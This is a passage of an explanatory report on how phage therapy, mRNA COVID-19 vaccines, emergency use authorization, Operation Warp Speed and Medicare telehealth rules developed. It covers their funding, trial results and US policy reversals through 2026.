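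Lack of revenue is probably the most important obstacle, because money would also help with the other two by paying for larger trials, more phages and regulatory compliance. It would not guarantee success, since BX004 ran into side effects as well as a shortage of funds. But BiomX dropped BX211 despite encouraging results. *Bacteriophage therapy for multidrug-resistant infections* (Kim, Suh et al.) also describes sustained government support as crucial for widespread use.

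Penicillin had that kind of support during the war. The nearest equivalent for phages is the US military's support for Armata. The Defense Department contributed $26.2 million to diSArm. Williams (2026), in *NMRC Advances Bacteriophage Therapy to Phase 3 Clinical Trial*, reports that the Navy hopes AP-SA02 will give troops a treatment that works faster than antibiotics. In September, Armata Pharmaceuticals (2026) announced another $3.7 million in military funding.

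The next trial will probably have to be much larger. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the cure rate from 75% to 85%, researchers would need about 250 patients in each group, or roughly 12 times as many in total as diSArm enrolled. BioPharmCatalyst reported in *Definium DFTX Phase 3 GAD Success; Armata ARMP FDA Breakthrough* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration had agreed that Armata could proceed to Phase 3, the final stage of testing, and in September had given AP-SA02 a status meant to speed up development. Armata had expected to start the trial in the second half of 2026 and was still planning it in early October, according to Corbit's *Armata Strengthens Phage Therapy Patents Ahead of Planned Phase 3 Trial* (2026).

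## COVID-19, mRNA vaccines and emergency approval, 1990–2021

At the start of 2020, no large trial had shown that mRNA vaccines worked, and the same was true of phage therapy. By that December, two mRNA vaccines had been tested in trials with a combined total of more than 70,000 participants, and Americans were receiving them under an emergency law that Congress had passed in 2004 with bioterrorism in mind. The pandemic brought money and urgency, but much of the science and the legal route already existed.

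### How an mRNA vaccine works

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is a working copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein. Traditional vaccines contain a weakened or killed virus or one of its proteins, and some newer ones use a harmless virus to carry a gene into the body. An mRNA vaccine contains only the instructions for a viral protein. In the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, that protein is spike, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. The vaccinated person's cells make spike for a short time and display it on their surface. The immune system learns to recognize it and produces antibodies and T cells that can attack the real virus later. The mRNA never enters the nucleus, which contains the cell's DNA.

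Older ways of making vaccines generally require growing cells in large vats. Manufacturers of mRNA copy it from a DNA template with an enzyme, usually one from a phage called T7. To target a different virus, they change the sequence and keep most of the process, so the method appealed to people planning for pandemics.

### Inflammation and delivery

Researchers first tested mRNA vaccines in mice in the early 1990s, but inflammation caused by laboratory-made mRNA held the technology back, as did the mRNA's tendency to break down before enough of it entered cells. According to *mRNA-Based Personalized Cancer Vaccines*, most companies that had tried mRNA vaccines gave up in the 1990s because stable mixtures of mRNA and fats cost too much to make.

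The biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman worked on the first problem at the University of Pennsylvania. They noticed that dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to intruders, reacted to laboratory-made mRNA as if it were foreign, but not to mRNA from mammalian cells. RNA has four bases, abbreviated A, U, G and C, and mammalian cells chemically alter many of them. Karikó and Weissman therefore made several versions of mRNA, each with a different altered base, and added them to dendritic cells. Replacing the U with an altered form, such as pseudouridine, stopped the cells from reacting. They published the result in 2005. The Nobel Assembly's *The 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2023) reports that they showed in 2008 and 2010 that cells also made much more protein from the altered mRNA, because it was less likely to activate an enzyme that limits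 protein production.

Delivery improved more gradually. mRNA has a negative charge, so in the 1980s chemists wrapped it in positively charged fats, which held it well but had harmful side effects in living animals. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed fats whose charge depends on acidity. They are positive in the acid used during manufacture, which lets them trap the mRNA, and become neutral and much less toxic in the bloodstream. Companies then screened large numbers of such fats to find better ones. The resulting particles, called lipid nanoparticles, also contain cholesterol and two other ingredients. *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines* notes that in 2018 regulators approved the first medicine to use them, Onpattro, which contains a different kind of RNA.

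The COVID-19 vaccines also depended on a way to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell, because antibodies work best against that shape. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities had learned to do this with such proteins by altering a few of their building blocks. They had already done it for the coronavirus that causes MERS, according to the Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023).

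### The field in 2019

CureVac and BioNTech in Germany and Moderna in the United States led the field. CureVac had begun a human trial of a rabies vaccine in 2013. Moderna had tested vaccines against Zika and two kinds of bird flu, and BioNTech worked mainly on cancer. No regulator had approved an mRNA product, and nobody had completed a large trial of one.

US public funding for mRNA vaccines was modest before the pandemic. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, searched grant and contract records and found $337 million of directly related spending from 1985 to 2019, in 2022 dollars, or less than $10 million a year on average. The largest item was a $148 million award to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine, so 44% of the total was a response to an earlier epidemic. The count is conservative because it leaves out $5.9 billion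 of indirectly related grants.

Investors disagreed about the companies' prospects. Moderna raised about $600 million when it went public in December 2018, a record for a biotechnology company. BioNTech went public in October 2019 and raised $150 million, little more than half of what it had originally sought.

### Stalled or only unproven?

*Could we have had mRNA vaccines earlier?*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues that the technology had stalled for lack of resources. NIH and other funders turned down Karikó and Weissman's proposals. Leading journals rejected their 2005 paper as an incremental improvement, and their company closed in 2009. A former colleague told Times Higher Education that when he asked why the work was not appearing in the top journals, Weissman would say that "no one believed the data". Failed HIV vaccines based on other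 genetic methods had made the whole area look unpromising, and large drug companies saw little profit in vaccines. IFP reasons that if government money could solve the remaining problems within months in 2020, the obstacle had been a lack of money.

Money alone would probably not have produced an equally good coronavirus vaccine in 2008, because the best delivery particles and the stabilized spike were products of the 2010s. CureVac's experience also suggests that inflammation caused by unaltered mRNA was a real problem. Its COVID-19 vaccine used unaltered mRNA and a dose of 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer and BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. Its efficacy in a large trial was only about 48%. The Nobel Prize background paper attributes this mainly to the low dose, which altered bases would have allowed the company to raise. The comparison is imperfect, since CureVac's participants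 faced newer variants of the virus.

Until 2005, mRNA technology was stalled by technical objections that nobody could answer. By 2019, researchers had answered most of them in the laboratory and in small trials, and the technology was moving again, though slowly. Its position was closer to that of penicillin in 1941 than to that of a closed reactor. It still lacked proof in a large trial and a buyer that would make such a trial worth paying for.

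Nobody knows how long it would have taken to show that mRNA vaccines work if there had been no pandemic, but IFP thinks it would have taken many more years. The first large trial might also have failed. Moderna's most advanced vaccine in 2019 was against cytomegalovirus, and it failed its large trial in 2025.

### From the anthrax letters to emergency use authorization

The legal route to emergency approval began with the anthrax attacks in the fall of 2001, when someone mailed spores to American politicians and news organizations. Eleven people developed inhaled anthrax and five of them died, according to *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax*. Officials had struggled to coordinate the use of preventive medicines, and no agency was clearly responsible for weighing their risks and benefits in an emergency.

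Congress responded with the Project BioShield Act of 2004. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes the act's three parts, which paid for medicines against biological and other weapons, supported research on those medicines, and made them easier to use in an emergency. The first part made the government a buyer for products that had almost no ordinary market. *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains that officials could spend the money only on medicines against threats that the Department of Homeland Security had declared serious enough to affect national security.

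The third part created the emergency use authorization (EUA), with which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can let people use an unapproved product, or an approved one for a new purpose, during a declared emergency. Unlike compassionate use, an EUA can cover mass vaccination. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* sets out the conditions:

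- The disease or condition is serious or life-threatening.
- The evidence as a whole gives reason to believe that the product may be effective.
- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The phrase "may be effective" sets a much lower standard than full approval, which normally requires substantial evidence from controlled trials. In return, the permission is temporary. *Expediting approval for medical countermeasures to address high burden disease* notes that the FDA can end it when, for example, an approved alternative appears. In the terms used earlier, an EUA lets a high B temporarily outweigh the objection that the evidence is weak, without treating that objection as settled.

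The first emergency use authorization (EUA), in 2005, covered an anthrax vaccine for the military. A federal judge had stopped compulsory vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax, and the EUA let the program continue with volunteers.

The FDA first used the new power widely during the swine flu pandemic of 2009. It authorized three flu drugs, including peramivir, an experimental intravenous drug. Between October 2009 and June 2010, doctors gave peramivir to 1,274 hospitalized patients, according to *Peramivir*. This emergency use did not show that the drug worked for the severely ill patients who received it. The FDA did not fully approve peramivir until December 2014, and then only for adults with uncomplicated flu.

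Congress amended the emergency use authorization (EUA) law in 2013, 2016 and 2017. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* lists further EUAs for H7N9 flu, MERS, Ebola, enterovirus D68 and Zika, mostly for diagnostic tests. Before 2020, the FDA had never used an EUA to offer a new vaccine to the general public.

### The Ebola vaccine that waited for an outbreak

A promising product could stall for lack of a buyer, as a vaccine against Ebola did. In the early 2000s Canadian government scientists in Winnipeg put the gene for Ebola's surface protein into a livestock virus. The resulting vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV, protected monkeys completely in a study published in 2005. But Ebola outbreaks were small, brief and confined to poor countries. Canada licensed the vaccine to a small American company in 2010 for about C$200,000, and nobody tested it in a human trial for years.

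The West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people, changed that. The first human trials began in October 2014, and Merck bought the rights the next month. By spring 2015, the World Health Organization and its partners had started a large trial in Guinea.

Cases were already falling, so a trial that vaccinated people at random might have ended with too few infections to show whether the vaccine worked. The researchers instead used ring vaccination, a method from the campaign against smallpox. When someone fell ill, they listed that person's contacts and the contacts of those contacts as a ring, then randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or after 21 days. This let everyone eligible eventually get the vaccine and focused the comparison on the people most likely to be exposed.

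| | Immediate vaccination | Delayed vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Rings | 51 | 47 |
| People vaccinated | 2,119 | 2,041 |
| Ebola cases from day 10 onward | 0 | 16 |
| Rings with such cases | 0 | 7 |

The researchers left out the first nine days because people who fell ill then had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could work. They estimated the efficacy at 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 100%. Counting rings is safer than counting people, because one infected person can infect others in the same ring. If the vaccine did nothing, the chance that all seven affected rings would fall in the delayed group is

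(47/98) × (46/97) × (45/96) × (44/95) × (43/94) × (42/93) × (41/92) ≈ 0.0045,

or less than 1 in 200. However, the zero counts only people who received the vaccine, while the 16 cases include eligible people who had not agreed to take it. This may have made the vaccine look somewhat better than it was.

Regulators in Europe and the United States approved Merck's Ebola vaccine in late 2019, more than three years after the epidemic. Merck had spent heavily on a product whose main market had largely disappeared. IFP reports that this experience was one reason Merck's executives decided not to prioritize a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2020, since they thought the new disease might fade too. A short-lived need can therefore make companies less willing to respond to the next one.

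### 2020, month by month

The table covers the first two mRNA vaccines to reach the American public, one from Moderna and the other from BioNTech and its partner Pfizer. Phase 1 trials test safety in a small group, phase 2 trials test the immune response in a larger group, and phase 3 trials involve thousands of people and test whether the vaccine works.

| Month | Vaccines | Money and rules |
|---|---|---|
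| January | Chinese researchers post the virus's genetic sequence around the 10th | The US declares a public health emergency |
| February | Moderna ships its first trial doses to NIH | A White House adviser proposes a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines |
| March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine on the 16th | Congress passes a $2 trillion relief law |
| April | BioNTech begins its first trial, in Germany | The US promises Moderna up to $483 million |
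| May | Moderna begins phase 2 | The US announces Operation Warp Speed on the 15th |
| June | Moderna settles on a dose for phase 3 | The FDA asks for an efficacy of at least 50% |
| July | Both phase 3 trials begin on the 27th | The US orders 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion |
| August | Recruitment continues | The US orders 100 million doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion |
| September | Pfizer enlarges its trial from 30,000 to about 44,000 people | Nine companies pledge to wait for phase 3 results |
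| October | Moderna finishes recruiting | The FDA asks for a median of two months' follow-up |
| November | Both companies announce strong results | Both apply for an EUA |
| December | First US shots outside trials on the 14th | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine on the 11th and Moderna's on the 18th |

Moderna had a vaccine design within two days of the release of the virus's genetic sequence, as Maclean's recounts, and gave its first dose about nine weeks later. The company was already working with NIH on a MERS vaccine and could reuse that approach. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that developed its mRNA vaccine much more slowly, and concluded that years of earlier research and trials had given the two an advantage. This conclusion fits Moderna's timetable, but it rests on only one comparison, and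 the companies differed in other ways.

For vaccines, the FDA asked for phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in "a clear and compelling manner", which was much more than the EUA law required. In March it had authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospitalized COVID-19 patients on thin evidence, and in June it withdrew the authorization because the drug was unlikely to work. A similar mistake with a vaccine would have been far more serious because millions of healthy people would receive the vaccine.

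### Operation Warp Speed and paying in advance

Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defense departments, aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. IFP puts the program's total allocation at $18 billion.

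The program backed several approaches at once, as the Office of Scientific Research and Development had done in the Second World War. It supported two vaccines that used mRNA, two that used a harmless virus as a carrier, and two that used purified proteins. Many experts initially preferred the carrier-virus vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca because researchers had already tested that method against several diseases.

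The program needed several candidates because most vaccines fail in clinical trials. IFP cites research in which between 6% and 11% of vaccines passed. If each of six vaccines has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Three of the program's six had US authorization by the end of February 2021. The historical rate was probably too pessimistic for these vaccines, because the program chose types that looked ready for large trials and the coronavirus proved a much easier target than HIV.

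Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress had created in 2006 to support the late-stage development of products against health emergencies. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) describes BARDA as a minor agency before the pandemic, with less than $3 billion to spend from 2014 to 2018. By April 2021 its COVID-19 contracts totaled $26.5 billion. The anthrax letters had led to both a legal power and, indirectly, an agency with experience of buying products that did not yet exist.

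Lalani and colleagues found that the government spent $31.6 billion on mRNA vaccines between January 2020 and March 2022.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying doses | $29.2 billion | 92% |
| Clinical trials | $2.2 billion | 7% |
| Manufacturing and basic or applied research | $108 million | less than 1% |

Moderna received $10.8 billion, including large sums for trials. Pfizer and BioNTech received $20.4 billion, mostly for doses, and Pfizer took no US money for development. Pfizer's July contract promised payment only for doses that the FDA had authorized, so Pfizer still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail. Like Microsoft's contract with the owner of Three Mile Island, the Pfizer contract removed the risk that demand would vanish, a risk that had discouraged Merck.

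Gross and Sampat point out a drawback of these US contracts, which is that they named particular companies, so officials had to choose winners. Economists had proposed avoiding this choice with advance commitments that any successful company could claim.

The $13 billion expense was small compared with the cost of delay. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion in health and economic losses through 2021, or about $24 billion a day if spread evenly over 22 months. If vaccines could prevent only a tenth of those losses, the spending would pay for itself by making vaccines available less than a week earlier. A private company had much less reason to spend that money, since most of the benefit would go to other people.

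### What the trials found

In both phase 3 trials, half of the participants received the vaccine and half a placebo, in two doses. The researchers then counted people who developed symptoms and tested positive, starting 7 days after the second dose in Pfizer's trial and 14 days after it in Moderna's. Efficacy is

1 − (rate of illness among the vaccinated ÷ rate of illness in the placebo group).

| Vaccine | Participants | Time between doses | Cases with vaccine | Cases with placebo | Efficacy |
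|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | about 43,500 | 21 days | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 28 days | 11 | 185 | 94.1% |

Because the groups in each trial were almost equal in size, the case counts alone give nearly the reported efficacy, at 95.1% (1 − 8/162) and 94.1% (1 − 11/185). Several more cases in either vaccine group would hardly have changed the conclusion, whereas the results of the phage trials depended on a handful of patients.

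The pandemic made such quick results possible. Fewer than 1 in 100 people in Pfizer's placebo group had become ill when the researchers did the main analysis. If the virus had been spreading at a tenth of the rate, the trial would have needed about ten times as many participants or ten times as long to collect the same number of cases. Widespread infection made a vaccine more valuable and also made it easier to prove that one worked. By contrast, the Ebola researchers in Guinea had to find their cases while the epidemic was dying out.

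By December 2020, the trials had not shown how long protection lasted or whether one dose was enough, and they had excluded pregnant women and most children. They were also too small to detect rare side effects. Early US monitoring found 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. At that rate, the roughly 43,000 vaccine doses given in Pfizer's trial would produce about 0.5 cases on average, so the trial could easily have missed the problem even if it had included people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines.

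### What the companies shortened and what they kept

A new vaccine usually takes about ten years or longer to develop. Before COVID-19, the record was four years, set by Merck's mumps vaccine in 1967. Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months from the release of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization. GAO examined how the six companies in Operation Warp Speed had saved time.

| Step | Usual practice | In 2020 | Time saved |
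|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Largely finished before human trials | Partly alongside trials, or replaced by data from similar vaccines | Not measured |
| Trial phases | Mostly one after another | Overlapping or combined | Months |
| Review of data before phase 3 | About 6 months at one company | 3 weeks at the same company | About 5 months |
| Large-scale production | Mostly after successful trials | During the trials | Not measured |
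| Safety follow-up before the FDA's decision | At least 6 months | A median of 2 months | About 4 months |
| Small human trials before phase 3 | Required | Kept | None |
| Placebo-controlled phase 3 trial | Normal | Kept, with tens of thousands of people | None |

Only the data review and the safety follow-up were clearly shorter than usual. The three-week data review could still have been as careful as a normal one, which can take longer because companies have less reason to hurry and may wait for a meeting with the FDA. The shorter follow-up gave regulators less information, which the FDA accepted partly because most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination.

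The companies ran other steps in parallel. Every company that had started a phase 3 trial by January 2021 did so before completing its phase 1 trial, but only after seeing early data on safety and immune response from a small group. One company, which already had more than ten toxicology studies of vaccines made the same way, considered separate animal studies for COVID-19 unnecessary before going ahead. Another did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose and acknowledged that it might be giving people more than they needed.

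Making doses before approval risked money but not patients' safety, because the companies could throw the doses away if a vaccine failed. Two companies told GAO that they normally proceed one step at a time, partly to limit financial risk. The owner of an idle reactor also waits to limit financial risk. Advance purchases and public funding gave the vaccine companies less reason to wait.

The savings in the table overlap, so they cannot be added up. But shorter review and follow-up account for only about nine months of a difference of at least nine years. Most of the rest must come from research finished before 2020, overlapping work, the rapid spread of the virus and the absence of long waits for funding.

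Manufacturing was harder to speed up. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, about a fifth of the program's goal of 300 million. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. The government gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts and worked to speed up visas for foreign technicians. Officials also asked for 16 Defense Department staff to help with quality control at two factories.

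The phase 3 trials continued after the authorizations. In August 2021, after researchers had followed many participants for at least six months, the FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over. By then the original objection, that nobody had shown mRNA vaccines to work in people on a large scale, no longer held, although political opposition later grew.

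## mRNA vaccines and telehealth after the emergency, 2021–2026

Sales of the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines peaked in 2022 and then collapsed. Moderna sold almost nothing else in these years, so its total revenue followed the same course as Pfizer's vaccine sales.

| Year | Moderna's revenue | Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $18.5 billion | $36.8 billion |
| 2022 | $19.3 billion | $37.8 billion |
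| 2023 | $6.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 2024 | $3.2 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2025 | $1.9 billion | just over $4 billion |

Revenue fell even though prices rose. The US government paid Pfizer $19.50 a dose in 2020. When private insurers and pharmacies took over most of the buying in the fall of 2023, list prices were around $120 or more.

About 70% of Americans had completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccine by May 2023, but only about 17% had taken the updated booster offered from September 2022. Roughly 23% of adults took the 2023–24 vaccine, and a similar share took the 2024–25 vaccine. Pharmacies gave even fewer shots in the fall of 2025.

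Moderna recovered slightly in 2026. Moderna (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $1.3 billion and raised its forecast for revenue growth that year to 15–25%, which implies annual revenue of about $2.2 to $2.4 billion. The company made its first quarterly profit since 2024, according to El Español's *Moderna logra su primer beneficio trimestral desde 2024 y eleva previsiones* (2026). But pharmacies stock up for winter in the third quarter, and Moderna had lost $0.8 billion in the second. Lower research spending also contributed to the profit, according to dpa-AFX's *Moderna Turns To Q3 Profit, Revenue Rises 29%* (2026).

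### The American reversals

The US public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023. The vaccines' emergency use authorizations stayed in force because they depended on a separate declaration. The larger changes came after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025.

That May, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. Kennedy also withdrew the recommendation that healthy children and pregnant women get COVID-19 vaccines. In June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccine.

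On August 5, 2025, HHS announced that its biodefense agency, BARDA, would wind down mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from several others and turned down proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur, so some of the 22 projects had not yet begun. It let a few late-stage contracts finish, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA. The total is far less than the government spent during the pandemic, but more than all the direct public spending on mRNA vaccines that Lalani and colleagues found for the 35 years before it.

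Later that month the FDA ended the remaining emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines. It approved the new season's vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that puts them at higher risk. In October the CDC stopped giving any age group a blanket recommendation to get the vaccine and instead advised people to decide individually with a doctor, nurse or pharmacist.

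BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that a federal court blocked several of Kennedy's changes to vaccine policy in early 2026. HHS appealed the ruling, which left the country without a working ACIP. The CDC has since told doctors that the July 2025 COVID-19 recommendations remain in effect for the 2026–27 season because of the legal uncertainty, according to NCPA's *Guidelines on COVID-19 vaccines for this respiratory season* (2026). Medical societies now publish their own advice. *Medical groups offer vaccine guidance to fill federal vacuum* (Stein, 2026) describes this as a response to an unprecedented absence of federal guidance.

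State legislators went further than Kennedy but had less success. In 2025, they introduced bills in at least seven states to ban or restrict mRNA vaccines. A Minnesota bill would have classed the vaccines as weapons of mass destruction, and one in Iowa would have made it a misdemeanor to give them. None of the bans became law that year. Montana's House rejected one by 66 votes to 34. Democrats held 42 seats, so at least 24 Republicans voted against it.

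The FDA reversed its position on Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva, within six months. In February 2026 it refused to review the application because Moderna had compared the vaccine with a standard flu shot rather than the stronger one recommended for older people. It agreed to a review after Moderna proposed separate approvals by age. An advisory panel backed the vaccine unanimously in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*), and the FDA approved it on August 5, exactly a year after the BARDA announcement. The vaccine has full approval for people aged 50 to 64. Its approval for older people depends on a further trial (Shroff, 2026, *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*).

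### Testing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that people needed the vaccine less. COVID-19 caused or contributed to about 460,000 American deaths in 2021, 245,000 in 2022, 76,000 in 2023 and 47,000 in 2024. Most people had some immunity by then. In a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten of those who did not plan to get the updated vaccine said a major reason was that they didn't think they needed it, and a similar share cited side effects.

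Other countries also cut back, without a comparable political fight. Denmark stopped offering boosters to most people under 50 in the fall of 2022. In 2025 Britain raised the usual age for its fall vaccine from 65 to 75, largely because vaccinating younger people no longer seemed worth the cost. Yet that September Moderna opened a factory in England under a ten-year agreement with the British government. Falling need can explain the narrower recommendations and much of the lost revenue, but not why the United States canceled work on bird flu vaccines, because bird flu had been spreading through American dairy herds since 2024.

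Party politics fits the dates of the federal reversals better. The public also split along party lines from the start. In December 2020 the health research group KFF found that 86% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans expected to get vaccinated. By September 2021, 90% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans had done so. Intentions and actions are different measures, but the gap was about 30 points both times. The gap appeared before the Biden administration announced its main vaccine mandates and before doctors had identified myocarditis as a side effect.

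However, Republicans had sponsored the vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, and President Trump once called them a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). Party loyalty alone would have led Republicans to take pride in the program. The cancellations followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

Resentment of mandates may help explain why this did not happen. Between 2019 and late 2022, the share of Republicans who thought parents should be free to refuse the measles vaccine for schoolchildren rose from 20% to 44%, though the vaccine itself had not changed. The polls can't separate anger about mandates from other pandemic disputes, such as those over school closures, but it is hard to explain why opposition spread to older vaccines by doubts about mRNA alone.

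The mRNA vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. In 2021, American doctors and patients reported about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17. For the 2023–24 vaccines, the FDA estimated 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24 and 8 per million among everyone under 65. Most patients recovered quickly. In October 2021, Sweden, Denmark and Finland restricted Moderna's vaccine for young people or young men but continued vaccinating, so the side effect did not have to cause a wider backlash. However, it gave people who already distrusted the vaccines a true example to cite.

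Many Americans at first distrusted the speed of vaccine approval. In September 2020, 77% told Pew that a COVID-19 vaccine would probably be approved before anyone fully knew whether it was safe and effective. In June 2021, about three in ten unvaccinated adults told KFF that full approval would make them more likely to get the shot. The FDA granted full approval two months later, but no lasting rise in first doses followed, so speed was probably not the main objection for many of these adults.

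The dates suggest that uptake fell in both parties because the need fell, and that politics determined what the government did to the technology. Mandates and side effects seem to have deepened an existing division.

### The critics' case

HHS justified the cancellations by saying that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". Kennedy wanted to move the money to whole-virus vaccines and others that he thought would keep working as viruses mutate.

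Part of this criticism is correct. Protection against infection fades within months, and new variants partly evade it. Another dose now offers little benefit to a healthy young person who has already had COVID-19, so even a rare side effect matters. No large placebo-controlled trial has shown how much another dose reduces severe disease in such people. Denmark and Britain reached similar conclusions about who should get the vaccine.

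But protection against severe illness lasts longer. Over six months, American veterans who got both the 2024–25 COVID-19 vaccine and a flu shot had 39% fewer hospital admissions for COVID-19 and 64% fewer deaths from it than those who got only the flu shot. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from healthier habits among those who got both. Mutations also help flu viruses evade older types of vaccine, so manufacturers update those every year too.

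The argument about flu is even weaker. In a trial of more than 40,000 people aged 50 and over, those given the mRNA vaccine mFlusiva had 26.6% fewer cases of flu than those given standard-dose shots. If a standard shot prevents 40% of cases in some season, mFlusiva would prevent about 56%, because it would cut the remaining 60% to 44%. The trial did not show that mFlusiva works better than the high-dose shots recommended for people over 65, which was the FDA's original complaint.

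Scientists objected most to the cancellation of research on future threats. AJMC's *RFK Jr axes $500 million in funding for mRNA vaccine development* quotes Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia, who called the decision "just wrong" and warned that it could leave the country vulnerable in a pandemic. His warning is a better argument than any about current COVID-19 shots, because the main advantage of mRNA is speed, which matters little until another new virus appears.

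Some of Kennedy's supporters thought he had not gone far enough. In June 2026 they protested against the CDC's purchase of $1.55 billion worth of COVID-19 vaccines, as Kyrylenko (2026) reported in the conservative magazine The New American (*Kennedy's MAHA Allies Pressure CDC Over $1.55 Billion Covid Vaccine Buy*). The purchase was about three times the value of the canceled BARDA projects.

### What lasted

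The full approvals, the companies and much of their equipment survived, although the FDA narrowed the approvals. Moderna has opened factories in Britain, Canada and Australia, and mFlusiva became its fifth approved product. The European Union has contracted for up to 24 million doses of another of its products, a vaccine against RSV, a common lung infection.

Less money led to fewer projects. Moderna dropped three vaccine candidates in November 2025, according to BioSpace's *Moderna's mRNA-based melanoma vaccine shows encouraging 5-year survival*. Its norovirus vaccine did not succeed at an early check of its large trial, and the company is preparing to enroll more people. Public skepticism about mRNA may hurt sales even of mFlusiva, as Pecci (2026) explains in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle*.

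Cancer is now Moderna's largest bet. The company and Merck developed intismeran, a treatment made separately for each patient. Technicians compare the patient's tumor with healthy tissue, choose up to 34 mutated proteins and make mRNA that codes for them, so the immune system learns to attack any cancer cells left after surgery. The first randomized trial in melanoma, a skin cancer, began in 2019, before the pandemic, but COVID-19 revenue helped pay for later development.

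The table compares intismeran plus Keytruda, an existing immune therapy, with Keytruda alone. A hazard ratio of 0.58 means recurrence or death occurred at 58% of the rate in the comparison group.

| Trial | Patients | Follow-up | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2b | 157 | 5 years | 0.51 (0.29–0.89) |
| Phase 3 | 1,137 | about 2 years | 0.58 (0.45–0.75) |

After two years of the larger trial, 82.2% of patients given intismeran were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the other patients (Steinzor, 2026, *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*). The treatment thus prevented one recurrence or death for about every eight people treated. Severe side effects were about equally common in both groups. The groups did equally well for the first six months and then diverged, which fits a treatment that needs time to train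 the immune system.

It is too early to know whether patients live longer. Moderna's shares fell 21% after the results, partly because investors had hoped they would match the phase 2b figure. Analysts also asked whether giving immune therapy before surgery might work as well for less money. Even so, the results are strong evidence that mRNA can be useful outside infectious disease, where demand does not depend on a pandemic. HHS's cuts did not cover cancer research, though Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that experts expect the cuts to harm related fields.

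### Telehealth's temporary rules

The pandemic also revived telehealth, medical appointments by video or telephone. The technology had worked for years, but Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, generally paid for it only when patients lived in rural areas and traveled to a clinic for the call. Officials feared that easier access would lead to unnecessary appointments and fraud. In March 2020, Congress and the Department of Health and Human Services suspended most of these limits. Medicare telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

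Congress made home visits for mental health care permanent. It has kept extending the other rules without settling the objections.

| Congress acted | Rules extended to |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | about five months after the emergency |
| December 2022 | December 31, 2024 |
| December 2024 | March 31, 2025 |
| March 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| February 2026 | December 31, 2027 |

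The Medicare telehealth rules lapsed for 43 days during the government shutdown of October and November 2025, and Congress restored them retroactively. Congress has extended the rules only for short periods, partly because a permanent change would add more to the official estimate of Medicare's costs.

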